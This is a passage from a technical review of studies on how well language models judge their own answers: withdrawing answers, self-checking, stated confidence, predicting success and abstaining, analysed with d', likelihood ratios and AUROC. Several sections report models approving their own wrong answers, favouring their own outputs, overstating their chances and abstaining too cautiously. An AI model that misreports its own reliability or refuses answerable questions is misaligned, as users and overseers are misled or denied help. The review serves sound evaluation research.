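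| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12% | 2% | 0.84 | −1.59 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 12% | 0.71 | −0.81 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20% | 9% | 0.52 | −1.10 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 3% | 1% | 0.42 | −2.15 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8% | 95% | −3.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's withdrawal difference is more than three times Claude Opus 4.6's, but their d' values are almost the same. The difference shrinks when a model keeps nearly all its answers, so it partly measures the model's threshold for keeping an answer. Opus's warnings are stronger evidence than Haiku's mainly because Opus has a lower threshold. The figures for Opus are rough because it made few mistakes, and 12% of them is probably only a few answers. The rates may also include free-text questions that Cacioli later excluded because of grading errors. Including them would exaggerate how often the models kept wrong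 answers.

Nearly every model failed to detect some of its mistakes. The learning task included six questions designed to make a superficial pattern look like the right answer. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, yet kept and bet on every answer.

DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on each of the five tasks. On four of them, all its scored answers were right, so every answer it withdrew there was correct.

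Over the whole battery, R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers and only 8% of its wrong ones. This pattern, which would make a withdrawal strong evidence that an answer was right, may reflect a difference between tasks more than any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. R1 made no errors on four tasks and withdrew nearly everything on the fifth, so most of the wrong answers it kept probably came from the remaining task, where it declined almost every question before answering.

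R1's bets also contradicted its withdrawals. It withdrew 37% of its right answers while betting that they were correct. No other model did this on more than 0.6% of items. Cacioli suggests that R1's long reasoning raises enough doubt to trigger a withdrawal. Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 80B Think also reasons at length and kept 97% of its wrong answers. Cacioli's table of R1's bets and withdrawals covers only 248 of the 524 items, so missing responses may also account for part of the pattern.

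### When approval carries almost no information

A model judging its own answer can also fail because it repeats its original mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets, then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues also report that the odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This ratio is the odds of accepting a wrong answer divided by the odds of rejecting a right one, so it measures only how strongly the checks leaned towards acceptance, not how informative they were. A model that accepted a random 88% of answers would have a ratio of (0.88/0.12)², or about 54, and checks with a perfectly informative likelihood ratio could lean in either direction.

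The likelihood ratios show that the checks were poor. Averaged over the six models, the ratio ranged across the datasets from 1.05 to 1.3 for success reports and from 1.2 to 2.6 for failure reports. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, the models accepted 80% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, so neither verdict was much use.

Several experiments suggest that the check often repeated the original mistake. When a model solved the question again without seeing its first answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. When Jin and colleagues replaced the image with a similar one, 66% of the mistaken approvals remained, as did 70% of the correct ones. In terms of the two-signal example, the errors behind the answer and the check were highly correlated.

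Jin and colleagues then designed a check that gathers new evidence. The model first produces a rival answer and identifies a visible feature that would distinguish it from the original. It then examines the image for that feature without seeing either answer, and matches what it observed to one of them. The check reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 40%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted, from 84% to 62%. The average rates imply that d' rose from about 0.4 to 0.6 while the threshold moved from −0.8 to almost zero. The model therefore accepted fewer wrong answers mostly because it became stricter, and to a lesser extent because its judgment improved.

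Approvals from stronger models can be much more informative. In *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 29 models tried to reproduce the marks. The weakest accepted nearly every step. The table compares two of these models with the agents and the medical checks, using rates calculated from each paper's averages.

| | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | d' | Likelihood ratio, success | Likelihood ratio, failure |
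|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images, MedXpert-QA | 80% | 76% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Medical images, SLAKE | 88% | 68% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1, proof steps | 98% | 86% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Agents running tests | 90% | 39% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5, proof steps | 94% | 21% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 14 |

GPT-5 was more sensitive than GPT-4.1 and less inclined to accept everything, so its approvals were informative and its warnings were no weaker. These figures mix a model's own proofs with those of others. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught its smallest share of errors in its own proofs, but GPT-5 also caught its smallest share in Gemini's proofs, which suggests that those errors were harder to see.

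Stated confidence fails in a different way when a model gives nearly the same number every time. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* tests Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters. With a fixed output format, the model's AUROC2 was 0.47 on factual questions. When it could write freely, it scored 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on school mathematics, while its stated confidence stayed at about 99%. Of 3,019 short answers with stated confidence of at least 80%, 28% were right. A classifier that used the stated confidence, length, readability and other visible features of these answers scored 0.55.

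When the model answered the same question five times, agreement between the answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC2 of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics. The variation between answers reflected uncertainty that the model's stated confidence did not convey.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found the same clustering in seven other small models. The models gave at least 95% confidence on 92% of trivia answers, and two never went below 50% in more than 500 answers. AUROC2 ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, but all of that separation between right and wrong answers came from the minority with lower ratings.

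### Screening for unusable signals

Cacioli proposes checking whether a model's reports are usable before calculating anything else from them. The idea comes from personality questionnaires, in which psychologists look for signs that someone has answered carelessly or exaggerated before interpreting the answers. For language models, Cacioli turns confidence into a yes or no at 50% and applies the following tests:

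- If more than 95% of the reports are the same, or the model used fewer than three different confidence values, the signal is invalid.
- If any cell of the two-by-two table has fewer than five cases, there is too little data for a verdict.
- If the model reports failure on at least half of its right answers, its failure reports are mostly blanket caution.
- If it reports success on at least 95% of its wrong answers, its success reports are uninformative.
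- If it reports failure more often on right answers than on wrong ones, the signal points the wrong way.

The last three also require a confidence interval narrow enough to support the verdict. All seven small models failed the screen. Four of the 20 models in the battery failed an earlier version with simpler rules: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. For each model, Cacioli also correlated the decision to keep an answer with whether the answer was right. The correlation was at most 0.05 among the four models that failed, and it was usually weak even among the 16 that passed, averaging 0.18.

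The earlier version of the screen also passed some useless signals. Cacioli tested it on eight artificial response patterns, and it rejected the ones that always kept answers, always withdrew them or chose by coin toss. But it passed a pattern that kept a random 80% of answers. The screen therefore needs the correlation with correctness, which would expose that pattern.

The screen can also reject a useful signal. A model that withdrew 4% of its wrong answers and 0.1% of its right ones would fail for keeping too many errors. Failing it would be fair based on its success reports, but it would withdraw wrong answers at 40 times the rate of right ones. A single pass or fail for both kinds of report hides this difference. Similarly, the fixed 50% cut-off for stated confidence could fail a model whose ratings vary between 80% and 100%, even if that variation were informative.

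### Prompt wording and the habit of saying yes

All these results could depend on how researchers asked for the reports, and some clearly do. When Cacioli replaced the small models' numerical scale with ten phrases, accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt asked them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" but, as published, did not tell them to answer the question first. Many of the models may have returned only a confidence phrase. Gemma was given nearly the same phrases but was explicitly asked for an answer, and it got most questions right. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether small models can express confidence in words.

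The wording of a prompt can change a model's sensitivity as well as its threshold. In *Hard2Verify*, models had to find the first error, if any, in each proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52%, with flawed and flawless proofs weighted equally, when the prompt asked for that error directly. It scored 66% on the same proofs when the prompt asked it to mark every step and the researchers took the first step it marked as wrong. The score of gpt-oss-20B, a smaller open model, rose from 46% to 66%. Most other models also improved, though a few hardly changed or got slightly worse.

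A habit of saying yes cannot easily explain all of these results. Gemma replied Y to most of its own wrong trivia answers but to almost no unrelated ones, although both prompts asked for the same two letters. On the neutral sentence pairs, it replied Y to just 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. A fixed preference for the letter Y would not produce such different rates.

Jin and colleagues tested the habit more directly by having each of their six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. Some models accepted more answers than others, and some wrote more convincing mistakes. After adjusting for both differences, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

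Models might simply favour their own answers, right or wrong. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). The difference ranged from −7 to +26 points across models, and no single model's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Favouritism therefore explains part of the effect but probably not all of it, and shared blind spots would explain the rest.

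The objection is strongest against the battery. Cacioli accepts that keeping or withdrawing an answer may reflect a style of response as much as self-assessment, and R1's contradictory bets suggest that "withdraw" need not mean "I think this is wrong". Cacioli replies that a report can be useful if it tracks correctness, whatever process produces it. That is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a particular model with a particular prompt, but an uninformative report doesn't show that the model lacks the underlying information. The on-device model's stated confidence was useless, yet asking it the same question five times revealed much of the information that its stated confidence left out.

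## Predicting the result before trying

A model that predicts its result before trying can judge only how hard the question looks, given whatever it has learned about its own abilities or about language models in general. It has no answer or test output to check yet.

Part of the outcome may also be unpredictable, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model solves half its tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and knows which are which. If it predicts success on the easier half and failure on the harder half, it predicts success for 80% of its successful attempts and 20% of its failed ones. Both likelihood ratios are 4, and no forecaster who saw only the tasks could do better. A check made after the attempt could do better, because it can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

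### Optimistic estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, but every model still overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they could partly distinguish the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. More capable Claude models overestimated less and had higher AUROCs, though most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models. They found no such trend among the Llama or GPT models.

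Neither an average overestimate nor an AUROC shows whether low estimates deserve more trust than high ones.

Like other measures of calibration, an average overestimate depends on how well the model does the task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 is a large open model, Qwen3.5-9B can run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on such tasks. Each model gave five estimates per task after reading only the instructions, and the paper compared their average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts. In the table, the average estimate is the success rate plus the reported overestimate.

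| Task set | Model | Success rate | Average estimate | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 |

On TBLite, Tmax-9B overestimated its success rate by 16 points less than Qwen3.5-9B did, but 13 of those points came from solving more tasks and only 3 from giving lower estimates. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 by almost as much as their success rates fell, so their estimates did respond to difficulty.

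The estimates were much less useful for individual TBLite tasks. The models' Brier scores were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.40, in the order of the table. A constant forecast of each model's actual success rate would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Subtracting a model's average overestimate from all its estimates lowers its Brier score by the square of that overestimate, which gives about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. Even with this correction, the models would have done little or no better than the constant forecast.

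On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of solving it. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Their predictions were more accurate on another task, where GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and solved it 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and solved it once. Suvarna and colleagues don't report how often high and low estimates came true, so neither likelihood ratio is available.

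Looking at finished attempts gave Qwen3.5-9B information that it couldn't have had in advance. When it scored its own 32 attempts at each TBLite task and picked the one it scored highest, 54% of its picks succeeded, compared with 42% for random picks and 85% for perfect picks.

### Learning from failures

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models predict better after seeing their own results. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. Before accepting or declining each one, the model estimated its chance of success. It could still see the earlier contracts and their outcomes. The researchers ran 512 sequences, choosing tasks so that the model could solve half of them.

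Accepting a contract is a success report and declining one is a failure report. Because half the tasks were solvable, two averages are enough to recover the rates behind both likelihood ratios:

$$\text{hit rate} = \text{acceptance rate} + \text{profit}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \text{acceptance rate} - \text{profit}$$

where profit is the average number of dollars earned per contract offered. The two rates add up to twice the acceptance rate. As long as the model makes a profit, declining is therefore stronger evidence than accepting exactly when the model accepts more than half the contracts.

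Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far more than half the time, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, so its two reports were then about equally informative. Its profits rose, although its AUROC didn't. Claude Sonnet models in general and GPT-4.5 made much more money by the ninth contract, though their AUROC rose only slightly.

A change in threshold alone can produce this result. Suppose a model's d' stays at 1. With a threshold of −1.5, the model accepts 91% of contracts and earns an average of 7 cents per contract offered. Its likelihood ratios are 1.2 for accepting and 7 for declining. With a threshold of 0, it accepts 50% and earns 19 cents, and both ratios are 2.2. Its profit nearly triples, even though its predictions separate success from failure no better than before.

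GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero, so its acceptances carried almost no information. Its refusals might still have been informative, because a model that rarely declines can't earn much from declining, even if its refusals are correct.

All the models kept predicting success more than half the time on average, despite failing half the tasks. But they made up for some of this optimism by demanding a high estimate before accepting. Barkan and colleagues looked for the estimate p at which a model with w dollars switched from declining to accepting. At that point, the model should value the gamble as much as keeping what it has:

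$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where u is the value it places on a sum of money. If the switch comes at 80%, losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. Every model was averse to risk in this sense, and such thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. The models acted consistently on their estimates, so their losses came mainly from the estimates.

The experiment also gave models more chance to correct false predictions of success than false predictions of failure, because a model found out whether it could do a task only if it accepted the contract.

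The choice of tasks limits what the contracts can show about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two newer models. A model could tell these two sets apart just by knowing what language models generally find hard. The other 676 of the 1,140 tasks, on which the models' results differed, would have better tested whether a model knows its own abilities.

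### Estimates during a task

A model working through a long task can revise its prediction as it goes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target of this prediction as the chance of eventual success given everything that has happened so far. The correctness of the latest step is a poor target because many different steps can lead to a solution.

Barkan and colleagues asked five OpenAI and five Claude models for such an estimate after every command or other tool call on 499 software repair tasks. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than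 after their first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose early in the tasks and then fell below where they had started. The models' confidence first grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the ones they would fail. It then rose gradually on the failed tasks too, and the separation shrank. Several Sonnet models regained some of that separation when asked to reflect on their submitted work.

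Pooling the estimates from every step can make a model's foresight look better than it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* points out that a pooled score also reflects the depth and difficulty of the tasks. If long attempts usually fail, a model that lowered its estimated chance of success a little after every step would score well without knowing anything about the particular task. Barkan and colleagues avoided the effect of depth by comparing all tasks at the same step, using the last estimate for any task the model had already submitted. But they summarize the estimates with averages and AUROCs, so their study also leaves open whether predictions of failure are more trustworthy than predictions of success.

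### Whose ability the predictions describe

A model could predict its results fairly well without knowing anything specific to itself. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, and each model gave one yes/no prediction per question. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, scientific programming and two levels of competition mathematics.

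Moran and Whiting first looked for a common scale of difficulty behind the predictions. Models might agree about which questions are hard but have different thresholds for saying "yes". If two models rank the questions identically, but one says "yes" to the easiest 80% and the other to the easiest 50%, the ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.5. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a model says "yes" when a hidden signal, distributed as a bell curve, passes a threshold. The model's share of "yes" replies fixes its threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden signals that would produce the observed number of questions on which both say "yes". For the two models in the example, it is 1.

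A factor analysis of these correlations finds the single scale that accounts for the most variation. Among the 20 models, one scale accounted for 55% of the variation on the general-knowledge questions and 48% on the academic questions. A second scale accounted for another 29% on general knowledge, though Moran and Whiting argue that models with extreme thresholds inflate that figure. The evidence for a single scale is weaker on the legal questions, where the two largest scales were almost equal, at 36% and 31%. The replies on mathematics and programming didn't fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

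The common scale only moderately predicted which questions the models got right. On general knowledge, its correlation with a similar scale built from the models' results was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which the models nearly all agreed in their predictions or their results. On the harder mathematics problems, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Removing extreme cases lowers most correlations, so part of the drop was to be expected.

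The pairwise test asks whether differences between two models' predictions match differences in their results. If model A says "yes" and model B says "no", A should do better on that question if the predictions reflect individual ability. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let y be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The covariance between the two differences is

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(r_A,y_A)+\mathrm{Cov}(r_B,y_B)}_{\text{each model predicting itself}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_A,y_B)+\mathrm{Cov}(r_B,y_A)\big]}_{\text{each model predicting the other}}$$

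It is zero when the models predict each other as well as they predict themselves. Moran and Whiting measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which averaged 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on the harder mathematics problems.

Moran and Whiting estimated how high the correlation would be if each model's self-knowledge were entirely its own. They shuffled the questions separately for each model but kept every prediction with its result, which preserves how well a model predicts itself and removes any ability to predict the other model. The shuffled correlations were clearly higher than the real ones on every benchmark except the easier mathematics problems. With the same exception, the real correlation also disappeared when they compared only models with similar accuracy. A model's predictions therefore matched other models' results about as well as its own.

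For one or two models per benchmark, Moran and Whiting also asked for each prediction 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as a graded score. The table compares this score's AUROC with those of two other predictors. One is the average of all the models' single predictions. The other is a simple classifier they trained on features of the question and of the model's explanation for its prediction, such as length and words like "maybe" and "stuck".

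| Questions | Model | Own predictions | All models' predictions | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, easier | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics, harder | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
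| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The group predicted a model's results better than the model itself did in six of the seven cases. That alone doesn't prove a model lacks private knowledge, because averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors. The classifier beat the model's own predictions in four cases, so some explanations contained information that the final "yes" or "no" left out. However, the classifier, unlike the model, had learned from graded answers. Moran and Whiting don't publish the two-by-two tables needed to compare the accuracy of "no" and "yes" predictions.

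*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) supports the idea that much of this knowledge is general. Its method shows a model a record of its past attempts and their grades before the model settles on its confidence. Another model's record usually worked almost as well, but it failed where the two models made different errors.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which models choose whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The correlation between this choice and whether the model had answered correctly in an earlier test was at most 0.32. For a model that got half the questions right and chose to answer half, a correlation of 0.32 would mean a hit rate of 66%, a false-alarm rate of 34%, and a likelihood ratio of 1.9 for both reports. For five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the choice was still related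 to earlier correctness on all four question sets after the analysis controlled for surface cues such as question length. But models may share a sense of difficulty that goes well beyond such cues, and the analysis didn't compare a model's choices with other models' results.

### Solving the problem first

The easier mathematics problems were an exception in the pairwise test because some models worked on the problem when asked whether they could solve it. Many of the reasoning models' replies contained what looked like attempted solutions. The correlation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where its median was 0.129, and it was not statistically significant in pairs of models of the same type.

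Moran and Whiting counted a reply as an attempt if it had at least three of five features, such as numbered steps, words for calculation and a length of more than 120 words. They had no labelled examples to test this rule on, so they checked a sample of replies by hand.

If a model works through a task before predicting its result, it is judging an attempt it has already made. The prediction can still be useful, but it may take nearly as much computation as answering. Barkan and colleagues turned off reasoning for the single coding tasks to prevent such attempts, and their long software repair tasks were too large for a model to solve before giving its first estimate.

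Pairs of reasoning models showed no significant correlation, which is surprising because trying a problem should reveal a model's own difficulties. One possible explanation is that both models solved most of the problems, which would leave few questions on which their results differed.

### Rating effort and ability

In *Beyond Confidence*, 12 models completed 38 kinds of task and then rated seven aspects of each attempt from 1 to 10. The ratings that predicted failure better than confidence were usually effort or ability. On average, the best single rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence, depending on model type and task difficulty. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this advantage, but effort also added more information to confidence than any other rating did.

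Models' effort ratings may reflect more than a shared sense of which tasks are hard. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and the ratings still predicted failure after the analysis controlled for difficulty ratings from an outside source.

The advantage of effort mostly disappeared when six models gave their ratings before answering. *Beyond Confidence* ranked the questions by rating, measured the model's accuracy on the top-rated part of the list as that part grew from the first few questions to all of them, and averaged the results. A random ranking would score about the model's overall accuracy.

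| | Overall accuracy | Confidence | Effort | Ability | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

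Effort beat confidence only for Gemini and Llama, and ability was never clearly better than confidence. The average of all three ratings beat confidence for every model except Claude. Some of that gain may come from the average's finer scale, which produces fewer ties.

The models could also abstain after giving their ratings, and the abstention results do allow a comparison of predicted failures with predicted successes. On a set of factual questions designed to provoke invented answers, GPT-5.2 mini got 22.3% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, without giving a rating first, it answered 46.8% of the questions and got 43.6% of those right. It therefore answered 20.4% of all the questions correctly, or 91.5% of those it could get right. By the same arithmetic, it answered 34% of those it would get wrong.

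| | Rating before the choice | d' | c | Likelihood ratio, success | Likelihood ratio, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | None | 1.8 | −0.48 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| | Confidence | 1.7 | −0.41 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| | Effort | 1.8 | −0.47 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| | All three | 1.8 | −0.43 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 1.8 | −0.42 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| | Confidence | 1.6 | −0.28 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| | Effort | 2.0 | −0.32 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
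| | All three | 1.6 | −0.03 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 1.2 | −0.44 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| | Confidence | 1.2 | −0.30 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| | Effort | 1.2 | −0.13 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| | All three | 1.2 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Abstaining was usually stronger evidence of failure than answering was of success, as the negative thresholds imply. DeepSeek's results show how much this depends on the prompt. Its sensitivity was the same in all four conditions, but each added request for self-assessment made it more cautious, until answering became slightly stronger evidence than abstaining. The share of its answers that were right rose from 36% to 44%, which would look like better self-knowledge to anyone who measured only accuracy. Claude's d' was highest when it rated effort, but each model could answer only about a fifth of the questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

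The reports were much less informative on very difficult mathematics problems. With no rating, GPT-5.2 mini's likelihood ratios were about 1.2 for answering and 2.4 for abstaining. When Claude rated effort first, it abstained on 67% of the problems, and 95% of those abstentions were justified. But it got 96% of all the problems wrong when it had to answer, so its abstentions were no better than random. *Beyond Confidence* scores abstention by combining the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of failures that the model avoided. On this measure, rating effort raised Claude's score across all the tasks from 0.32 to 0.59. Some of that improvement came from abstaining on mathematics problems, which Claude nearly always failed, and it showed no sign of being able to pick out the few it would solve.

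## What abstentions and refusals reveal

Researchers grade an abstention by asking the model the same question without letting it abstain. The abstention counts as a correct prediction of failure if this forced answer is wrong, and as a false one otherwise.

### Grading abstentions with forced answers

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It got 63.7% right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, for abstaining. This time GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. If it favoured the same answers both times, subtraction gives the rest of the table:

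| | Forced answer right | Forced answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 300 | 134 | 434 |
| Abstained | 337 | 229 | 566 |
| Total | 637 | 363 | 1,000 |

Only 40% of GPT-4o's abstentions were warranted, compared with 36% if it had abstained at random. The likelihood ratios were about 1.3 for answering and 1.2 for abstaining, so a user could learn little from either choice about whether GPT-4o knew the answer.

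This method is limited because a model's answer can change when the prompt does. Among the four real options, GPT-4o gave the highest probability to the same one under both prompts on 82% of the questions. Its probabilities for those options also shifted more on questions where it abstained, so the forced answer may often differ from the one it withheld. In the worst case, the two differ for about 180 of the 566 abstentions. The second prompt also included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Some abstentions may therefore reflect a belief that the right answer was missing rather than doubt about which option was right.

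Mentioning abstention only after the model has answered avoids these changes, but the model then judges a finished answer instead of deciding whether to attempt one.

### Testing whether confidence drives abstention

GPT-4o's abstentions could closely track its confidence but still predict its errors poorly. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in the first round, before the model could abstain. One measure was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. The other was the confidence the model stated in a separate step after seeing its answer.

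The probability-based measure predicted GPT-4o's later abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant text. The measure's standardized effect was about ten times larger than that of any other factor. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and each additional 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B gave similar results.

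Even so, confidence alone explained little of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit). On a separate set of questions, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had answered only the 434 questions with the highest confidence, about 94% of its answers would have been right, compared with the actual 69%. This estimate assumes that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal spread. GPT-4o had much better information about its errors than its abstentions reflected.

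A correlation can't establish that confidence causes abstention, so Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's internal activations. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. They calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations, then added it to or subtracted it from Gemma's activations on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without any change, on 66.5% when they pushed it furthest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it furthest towards high confidence.

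They estimate that 67% of this effect came from probability moving between the real answers and the abstention option, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. These percentages are less informative than they look because Gemma always gave the most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every real answer. The supposed cause, a shift in the gap between those probabilities, is therefore almost the same thing as the decision. The direction also came from that gap, so it may partly represent a readiness to abstain rather than confidence in the answer. The experiment shows that Gemma has an internal signal that controls abstention, but it is less clear that this signal is confidence.

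The signal also predicted correctness poorly. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it still answered at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. If the change did not alter Gemma's answers, about half of the extra answers withheld at the low-confidence extreme would have been right. Gemma's probability-based confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62, and a probe of its activations just before it answered had an AUROC of 0.59. Gemma therefore seems to have had little information about its errors to use, unlike GPT-4o, which had plenty but used little of it.

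Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the probability-based measure, although it was worse than that measure at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model with low confidence can therefore abstain even when it would have answered correctly.

In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold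 of 100%, so Gemma's apparent ability to follow a threshold depended on the wording.

### One added line and a stated threshold

Adam Kalai and colleagues have proposed putting the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than t.

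*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule. The main test used 12 versions of small open models, from three training stages in each of four model families. The table gives their average abstention rates on 500 factual questions. When the prompt included a threshold, it was 0.75.

| Prompt | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 4% |
| Scoring rule | 20% |
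| Scoring rule and "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |
| The same added line, without a scoring rule | 54% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", without a threshold | 55% |
| Rule stated as penalty points | 24% |
| First paraphrase of the rule | 35% |
| Second paraphrase of the rule | 10% |
| Scoring rule and "Keep your reply to a few words" | 9% |

Adding one line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.2). A model that followed the rule would have abstained at least as often at the higher threshold.

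The limited room to rise from a rate above 90% doesn't explain the result. Without the added line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. With the line, four other open models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

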